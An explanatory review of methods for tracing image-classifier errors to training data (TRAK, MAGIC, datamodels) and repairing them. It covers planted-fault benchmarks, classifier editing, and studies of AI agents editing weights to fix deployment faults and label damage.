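A short list of influential images is poor evidence that only a few images caused an error, because the method may have discarded thousands of small contributions. *STRIDE* (2026) also assumes that influence is sparse, but it reports tests of this assumption on several datasets, in which most influence came from a small fraction of the training examples.

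When many images each contribute a little to an error, their combined effect is much easier to measure if someone already knows which images to remove. Removing 2,000 images with a weight of 0.0005 each should lower the margin by 1.0. By the same formula, 16 networks are enough to detect that change, eight trained with the group and eight without. Zech and colleagues used this advantage when they varied the pneumonia rates at two hospitals, which changed a property of the whole dataset at once. Discovering that property by tracing single images would have been very slow.

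All these calculations also assume that the effects of different images add up. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge having "very little justification" for expecting a linear formula to describe the training of a deep network, and call its success an open question.

The assumption clearly fails when images are redundant. Suppose a training set contains ten near-identical photographs and any one of them is enough, so the margin drops by 1.0 only when all ten are missing. If each photograph has a chance $\alpha$ of being in the subset, its fitted weight is the chance that the other nine are absent, $(1-\alpha)^9$. With random halves, each weight is 0.002, so the predicted effect of removing all ten is only 0.02, far below the true effect of 1.0. With subsets of 10%, each weight is 0.39 and the predicted effect is 3.9, almost four times the true effect.

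Ilyas and colleagues similarly found that smaller subsets can reveal the combined effect of many similar images, but make it harder to identify the few images behind an unusual prediction. A network trained on a large subset has usually seen many planes against blue skies, so removing one makes no difference to its prediction for a typical photograph of a plane, even if together they matter a great deal. Smaller subsets sometimes leave out most of such a group. The researchers also trained 1.5 million networks on 10% subsets, which for some test images revealed near duplicates that the random halves had missed. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundancy makes attribution less accurate for language models as well.

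### Cheaper and more exact methods

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of networks needed to explain a mistake from 300,000, which few engineers can train, to between 5 and 100. For each network, it calculates how every training image would change the network's weights, and uses random projection to compress these millions of numbers into a few thousand. It then treats the network as a logistic regression on the compressed numbers, for which a reliable formula gives the effect of removing an example. It averages the resulting scores over the networks and sets small ones to zero.

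Park and colleagues tested the methods by training new networks on 100 random halves of the training set. For each test image, they measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. The times are for one fast chip.

| Method | Time, CIFAR-10 | Correlation, CIFAR-10 | Time, ImageNet | Correlation, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 14 days | 0.04 | over 69 days | 0.04 |
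| Datamodels (5,000 and 30,000 networks) | 42 hours | 0.20 | 1 year | 0.14 |
| TRAK (20 and 100 networks) | 20 minutes | 0.27 | 2 days | 0.19 |

TRAK beat datamodels here with less than a hundredth of the computing time, although datamodels improve with more networks. All the correlations are low, partly because the actual outputs were averaged over only five networks and were still very noisy. TRAK's scores were more useful for choosing images to remove. With 100 networks, TRAK found sets of images whose removal flips CIFAR-10 predictions about as well as datamodels did with 50,000.

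TRAK also showed that the most influential images are not always the most similar ones. Park and colleagues trained a CLIP model on captioned photographs and measured how removing training examples weakened the model's association between a test photograph and its caption. Removing the 400 examples with the highest TRAK scores lowered the similarity between the two by 0.36, while removing the 400 that the model represented as most similar lowered it by only 0.11. An engineer who looks for the cause of an error among similar-looking training images may therefore miss much of it.

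*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates influence exactly. It works backwards through every update made during training, from the loss on a test image to the weight $w_i$ that each training image has in the training loss. This gives the exact effect of reducing $w_i$ very slightly. To predict the effect of removing images completely, MAGIC assumes that the test loss keeps changing at the same rate until $w_i$ reaches zero, and adds up the effects of the removed images.

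When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because Ilyas and Engstrom removed far fewer images and started every network from the same weights. MAGIC also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard procedures don't. One workaround is to treat the network after a few hundred updates as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't measure the influence images had during those updates.

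MAGIC has no sampling noise, so it could in principle measure a weight of 0.0005. But flipping a prediction with such a diffuse cause means removing more than 2,000 images, or 4% of CIFAR-10, and MAGIC becomes less accurate as more images are removed. In a later test in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), its correlation was 0.91 with 1% of the images removed and 0.78 with 5%. Those images were chosen at random, so their effects partly cancelled out. Removing 2,000 images that all push the margin the same way is a larger change, which MAGIC may predict less well.

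For one test image, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the network, or about 15 minutes on CIFAR-10. Tracing all 10,000 test images separately would take more than 100 days. Chen and colleagues reduce the computation by tracing mixtures of test images and estimating the individual results. Using 100 backward passes for 500 test images, their method SPELL reached a correlation of 0.45 when 1% of the training images were removed. MAGIC needs 500 passes to reach 0.91. A second method, MAGE, estimates the largest influences more accurately but predicts the effects of removals less well.

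An engineer who has already found a weak group may not need either method. One pass can trace any mixture of test images, so it can trace the average loss on the whole group. With the compute of a few training runs, this would show which training images most increase the loss on, say, waterbirds on land.

### Limits of a list of influential images

Even an exact list of the most influential training images doesn't show what those images have in common. In Dietterich's insect photographs, every image of a class had the same kind of bubbles. The most influential training images for a stonefly photograph would probably have been other stoneflies, so the list would have looked sensible. Removing those images and retraining could not have shown whether the insects or the bubbles mattered, because both would have been removed together. To separate them, someone would have to change the images,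 for instance by erasing the bubbles.

Koh and Liang's method can estimate the effect of changing part of a training example. For the four children, it confirmed that the variable marking them as children was important. A photograph has pixels instead of named variables, so the result would be a heatmap that shows where the important feature is without identifying it.

The feature may even be invisible. In another experiment, Koh and Liang trained the last layer of a network on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. For 335 of the 591 test images that the network had classified correctly, they could flip the prediction by making an imperceptible change to a single training photograph. Someone who found the altered photograph at the top of a list would see nothing wrong with it.

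Ilyas and colleagues looked for shared properties by comparing the weights of many test images. Test images that depended on the same training images often had similar poses or colours. When they retrained without the training images that mattered most to such a group, accuracy on the group fell, so the groups reflect how the networks work. But a person still has to name the property that the images in each group share.

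An attribution method can only list images that are in the training set, so it can't identify missing ones. Casper's Bob suspected that his training set contained too few photographs of Black people. An attribution method would instead pick out images that are present, perhaps some photographs of gorillas. Deleting those might stop a particular mistake, but the classifier would still have seen too few Black faces. The same problem arises with the hospital records. The four children were the most influential patients, but the model failed because 20 others were missing, and the right repair was to put them back. If Koh and Liang had deleted all 24 children, the list of influential patients would have included no children.

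Some predictions change between training runs for reasons unrelated to the data, such as the random starting weights or the order in which the network sees the images. If an engineer removes nine images, retrains once and gets a different answer, the removal may not be the cause. Datamodels and TRAK therefore predict the average result over many training runs. MAGIC fixes the starting weights and the order of the images, so it explains one specific network. That suits an engineer who wants to know why a classifier already in use made a mistake, but the average matters more when planning a repair, because the repaired classifier will usually come from a new training run.

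Averaging out the randomness of training by retraining many times takes a lot of compute, especially when the effects are small. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of 50 examples in turn from a small language model's training data. It repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds, which took 2,550 training runs.

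## Planted faults and repairs to the weights

When a real classifier fails, it is hard to tell whether a diagnosis is right because nobody knows the true cause for certain. Researchers therefore plant faults on purpose, so they know the cause in advance. They can also use planted faults to compare Bob's kind of repair, which changes the data, with Alice's, which changes the network.

In these experiments, changing the weights worked best on faults that could be described briefly and reversed exactly, such as colour channels in the wrong order. It worked worst on networks that had trained for a long time on wrongly labelled photographs. Someone with the photographs could probably have fixed that problem by correcting the labels.

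### Treating snow as road

ImageNet has few photographs of vehicles on snowy roads, and classifiers trained on it often get such vehicles wrong. Bob would collect more of these photographs. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, instead changed one layer of a trained network so that it would respond to a snowy road as it does to an ordinary one:

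1. They took an ImageNet photograph of a police van and pasted a snow texture over the road.
2. They ran both versions through the network. For the snowy version they recorded $k$, the list of numbers that enters the chosen layer. For the original they recorded $v$, the list that leaves it.
3. They changed the layer's weights so that $k$ would now produce $v$.

In the simplest case, a layer just multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$, and the new weights are

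$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,u^\top}{u^\top k}.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. For any other input $k'$, the output changes in proportion to $u^\top k'$. The method chooses $u$ to overlap with the pattern for snow but as little as possible with patterns common in other images, so most outputs barely change. Real layers are more complicated, so a program searches for the best change of this form.

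Santurkar and colleagues tested the edit on Flickr photographs of seven classes in snow, such as school buses and fire trucks, with about 20 for most classes. The edit used a single example, a police van, but it lowered the error rate for several classes. Fine-tuning on the same example didn't help. The edit also did little damage elsewhere, as accuracy on the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a loss of three images.

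A larger experiment altered one kind of object or surface at a time, for instance by making wheels wooden. The researchers measured

$$\text{errors corrected} = \frac{\text{errors before} - \text{errors after}}{\text{errors before}},$$

which is negative if a repair causes more errors than it fixes. With three examples from a single class, edits often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the same examples fixed errors in that class but typically caused more errors than it fixed in the others.

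This is probably because fine-tuning uses the label. If the only snowy image shows a police van, associating snow with police vans lowers the loss. Fine-tuning had a similar problem with CLIP, which labelled household objects as iPods when someone attached paper with the word "iPod" to them. Editing the network to treat the word as blank paper fixed all of these errors. Fine-tuning fixed many of them, but the network could then associate the word with the class of the training example, or get worse at recognizing real iPods.

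This is a hard test for fine-tuning, because Bob would collect more than three photographs of one class. With snowy photographs of many classes, snow would no longer predict any one label. The experiments show that an edit needs much less data than a full dataset repair, but not that it works better. Someone also has to identify snow as the problem before making the edit. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the edit would be wrong if some classes can't be recognized without snow.

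### Triggers that a test set misses

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Stephen Casper, Li and colleagues tested how well interpretability tools help people find the cause of a classifier's errors. They planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet classifier by altering a small share of its training images. Four triggers were patches, such as a smiley face that made the network label an image "bullfrog". Four were styles, such as an elephant-skin texture that produced the label "ice cream", and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that produced the label "cicada".

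Triggers like these are Trojans, and testing can't reveal one that doesn't appear in the test images. On images without the trigger, a faulty network can give the same answers as a sound one, so its accuracy is the same overall and for every subgroup. A tool that only explains the network's answers on those images has no fault to explain. The network with the planted triggers did lose 2.9 percentage points of accuracy on normal images, but that loss doesn't show what the triggers are.

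Having the right images may not be enough either. The researchers tested whether 16 heatmap tools would highlight a patch in images that contained one. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector.

Other tools need no images of the trigger, because they build an image that pushes the network towards a chosen answer. Casper and colleagues showed the results of nine such tools to 1,000 people, who tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People chose correctly 47% of the time with the best tool and 49% with all nine together. With the best tool, they averaged about 80% for the objects and 51% for the patches, but only 12% for the styles, no better than guessing.

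Real faults could be harder to find than planted ones. The tools started from the class that the trigger produces, whereas an engineer might have to search 1,000 classes. Networks also tend to learn planted triggers especially strongly.

Bob might have done well here with access to the training set. The researchers relabelled about one image in 1,500 for each object trigger. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so roughly 850 photographs containing forks would be labelled "cicada", in a class that normally has about 1,300 images. Anyone who looked through the cicada images would see the problem at once. The benchmark didn't include this approach, and someone who downloads a finished network doesn't have the training images.

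### Whether heatmaps reveal known bugs

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of bug to find out which ones heatmaps reveal. For one network, they put every bird in front of the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned the shortcut and told the two backgrounds apart 97% of the time with no animal in the picture. All 15 heatmap tools tested gave weight to the background.

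The tools were much less useful for wrong labels. When the researchers flipped 10% of the labels in a training set, the heatmaps for the same image looked much alike whether the network had learned the wrong label or the right one. One family of tools was insensitive even to the weights in the network's higher layers, so it couldn't reveal that someone had reset them.

A heatmap that shows a bug may not change people's decisions. The researchers asked 54 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how ready a dog-breed classifier was for sale. With two of the heatmap tools, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With the third tool, it was 3 for both. Some people still recommended the network that relied on backgrounds. People firmly rejected networks trained on wrong labels, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong.

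These people at least had a heatmap that pointed to the background. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) argues that such tools can confirm a shortcut someone already suspects but are poor at revealing one that nobody expects. *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022) describes tests with hand X-rays in which the planted shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Blur is harder to show on a heatmap than a tag because it has no clear location.

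*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some tools may detect unknown shortcuts. However, its test compares explanations from networks with and without the shortcut, and an engineer with one suspect network usually has no version without the shortcut.

Adebayo also proposes using a small set of images to repair a trained network's weights. An expert labels the images and marks which features should matter, and a program adjusts the network until its predictions match the labels and it relies on the marked features. This can remove a shortcut without a new training set, but the expert has to know which features are legitimate.

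### Faults that arise after training

Some classifiers fail even though nothing is wrong with their training. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studied faults that arise when someone moves a finished network into a new system. The system might send the blue channel where the network expects red, or a conversion program might store some weights in the wrong order. The network still runs and gives plausible answers, but fewer of them are right.

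Bob would find nothing wrong in the training set, and retraining on it wouldn't help, because the new network would still be given photographs with reversed colours or go through the same faulty converter. He could spot reversed colours quickly by looking at the incoming photographs, but he couldn't tell from them that a converter had scrambled the weights.

The researchers gave each faulty network to an AI agent based on Claude Opus 5.5. The agent could read and edit the weights and run the network up to 50 times on a few hundred images. It could not use gradients, retrain the network, change the incoming images or see the original weights. Except in one round, nobody told it whether a fault existed. The researchers then scored its edit on images it had not seen:

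$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{score after the edit} - \text{score with the fault}}{\text{original score} - \text{score with the fault}}.$$

If a fault lowers accuracy from 70% to 50% and an edit raises it to 68%, the recovery is 0.9. A recovery of at least 0.8 counted as a repair.

Many of these faults have an exact inverse. Suppose the new system sends negatives, so that each pixel value $x$ arrives as $x' = 1 - x$. If the first layer computes $\sum_j w_j x_j + c$, then

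$$\sum_j w_j x_j + c = \sum_j (-w_j)\,x'_j + \Big(c + \sum_j w_j\Big).$$

Reversing the sign of the weights and adjusting the constant therefore restores the original output, apart from small effects at the image's edges in some networks. An agent that has identified the fault can calculate this edit without any more photographs.

The table shows the median recovery for a ResNet-50 in the round where the agent knew a fault existed. The script library is a set of standard repairs that the researchers chose in advance. Fine-tuning updated all the weights using 500 labelled images.

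| Fault | Agent | Script library | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour channels reversed | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| Noise written over some weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Images turned into negatives | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Images rotated by 90° | 0.95 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Filters flipped | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Weights stored in the wrong axis order | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Channels shuffled | 1.00 | 0.04 | −0.20 |

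Fine-tuning was at a disadvantage in this comparison because the classifier has 1,000 classes, and at least half of them had no image among the 500. On a network that labels every pixel with one of 21 classes, fine-tuning on 200 images did better, with recoveries of 0.60 to 0.98 in the first round. But when fine-tuning was applied to classifiers without a fault, it lowered their accuracy by 1.9 to 13 percentage points.

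Across all rounds, the agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty networks and left all 21 sound ones alone. It repaired 115 of the 124 networks it diagnosed correctly, 8 of the 25 it diagnosed partly correctly and none of the 13 it diagnosed wrongly. The last figure is less informative because the agent had declared 12 of those 13 networks sound, and so had no reason to repair them. The 115 of 124 is stronger evidence that the edit is easy once someone knows the fault. In most of the other nine cases, the agent couldn't calculate the inverse of the fault from what it had.

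After the main rounds, Li and colleagues used what they had learned from the agent's solutions to write a script that tests for a list of possible faults. The script repaired 30 of 48 networks, and the agent repaired 33. The researchers then planted five new kinds of fault, chosen because the script didn't cover them. The agent repaired all 15 networks and the script repaired 4. A script that covered these faults might find them too, but someone would have to think of each fault first, whereas the agent worked out what to test by examining the network.

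The agent relied on a record of how a healthy network behaves. During training, a ResNet-50 stores the typical mean and variance of the signals in many of its layers. The agent could compare these with the signals from incoming images and look for the first layer where they differed. Vision Transformers don't store comparable values, and an object detector in the study had stored values that didn't match its own signals. All 12 misses occurred on these two kinds of network. When the researchers supplied reference values for 12 faulty Vision Transformers, the agent repaired eight and missed none, compared with four repaired and four missed without those values.

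A large fault could also hide a small one. In 12 attempts on two kinds of network, the agent never found a flipped filter in a network that also had a shuffled layer. It tended to stop once it had fixed the larger fault and the remaining loss looked like noise.

All the faults were artificial and tidy, and real faults may be messier. The experiment also excluded the simplest remedy, comparing the deployed network with the original, which Li and colleagues recommend doing first whenever the original is available.

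### Damage from wrong labels

Training on wrong labels causes a different kind of damage. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) used mislabeled photographs to further train the last two layers of ten networks that recognize 12 cat and dog breeds. In each of two groups of four similar breeds, they labeled three breeds as the fourth. They saved each network at five points during this training and asked another AI agent, GPT-6 Astra, to repair each saved version. The agent received the damaged weights, the table of wrong labels and a description of the training, but no photographs and no undamaged copy of the damaged layers.

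| Rounds of faulty training | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks repaired, out of 10 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A repaired network had to come within 8 percentage points of the healthy network's accuracy, with a margin for chance. After eight rounds and an attempted repair, accuracy on the six breeds that had lost their names was still 29.9 points below the healthy network's on average.

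Unlike the agent in the deployment study, this one knew the cause exactly. But knowing that photographs of three breeds carried the wrong name doesn't reveal what the weights used to be. With the usual training procedure,

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = \theta_{\text{healthy}} - \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla L_t(\theta_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla L_t(\theta_t)$ measures how the loss at step $t$ changes with the weights at that moment. To undo the training, the agent would need the sum of all the steps, and each step depends on photographs it doesn't have. Early in the faulty training, most of the damage was a uniform shift in each row of weights, which the agent could estimate. Later the damage spread into the hidden units.

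The agent also made avoidable mistakes. It usually made the correction too small, and it never ran a repaired network before submitting it. Three programs it had written for successful repairs would together have repaired 9, 10, 5, 8 and 3 of the ten networks at the five stages. So the weights often held enough information for a repair, although an engineer would need photographs to tell which program had worked.

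In a smaller comparison of eight language models, only GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model, solved the task of repairing wrongly labelled classifiers, so the limit for agents may move quickly. The difference between the two studies' success rates can't be attributed to the type of fault alone, because the studies also used different agents and only Li and colleagues supplied labelled images. The decline within the table is better evidence, because the same ten networks appear at every stage.

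Agents do better at some narrow corrections when they have a few photographs. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) asked agents to move a bird species in Waterbirds from one class to the other, the kind of change that the mislabelled Eastern Towhee needs. The agents had the network's responses to five photographs of the species and 64 images whose predictions should stay the same. They mostly changed the last layer, the layer that Kirichenko and colleagues had retrained.

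Ropinski and Kranz also trained networks to be easier to edit by simulating such edits during training and penalizing those that failed or had side effects. For a Vision Transformer on Waterbirds, this raised GPT-6 Astra's net score from 0.50 to 0.74 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 0.33 to 0.76. But this training has to happen before the fault appears. According to Li and colleagues, the edits in this study also lowered accuracy by three to four points.

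### Choosing between the data and the weights

It makes sense to repair a fault in the data or in the weights, depending on where it is simpler to describe. The wrong breed names fit in a short table, but their effects spread through two layers of the network, so Bob could correct the names and retrain those layers. One operation on the weights undoes the flipped filters, which leave no trace in the training set.

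An engineer can often find out where the fault arose by running the original network in its original system on the misclassified photographs. If it classifies them correctly, the fault probably arose in deployment rather than in training. If it also gets them wrong, the cause is more likely to be the training data or the training method.

Access to the training data can determine which repairs are possible, wherever the fault arose. A hospital that bought its classifier without the training set can still try editing the weights or fine-tuning on a few hundred labelled X-rays, or it can ask the supplier for a better network.

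The time retraining takes also matters, but it varies greatly. Santurkar and colleagues trained their ImageNet classifiers for 90 passes through the training set, or about 115 million image presentations, while an edit took a little more than a minute. An edit would save almost no time on a small CIFAR-10 network that trains in seconds. Both kinds of repair also require testing for side effects.

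In the parable, a quick test on photographs of gorillas would have exposed the flaw in Alice's edit. The agents in the deployment study could test their edits on labelled images before submitting them, and none of their edits lowered a network's score by more than 0.03 points. The agent that tried to undo the wrong breed names had no photographs to test on.
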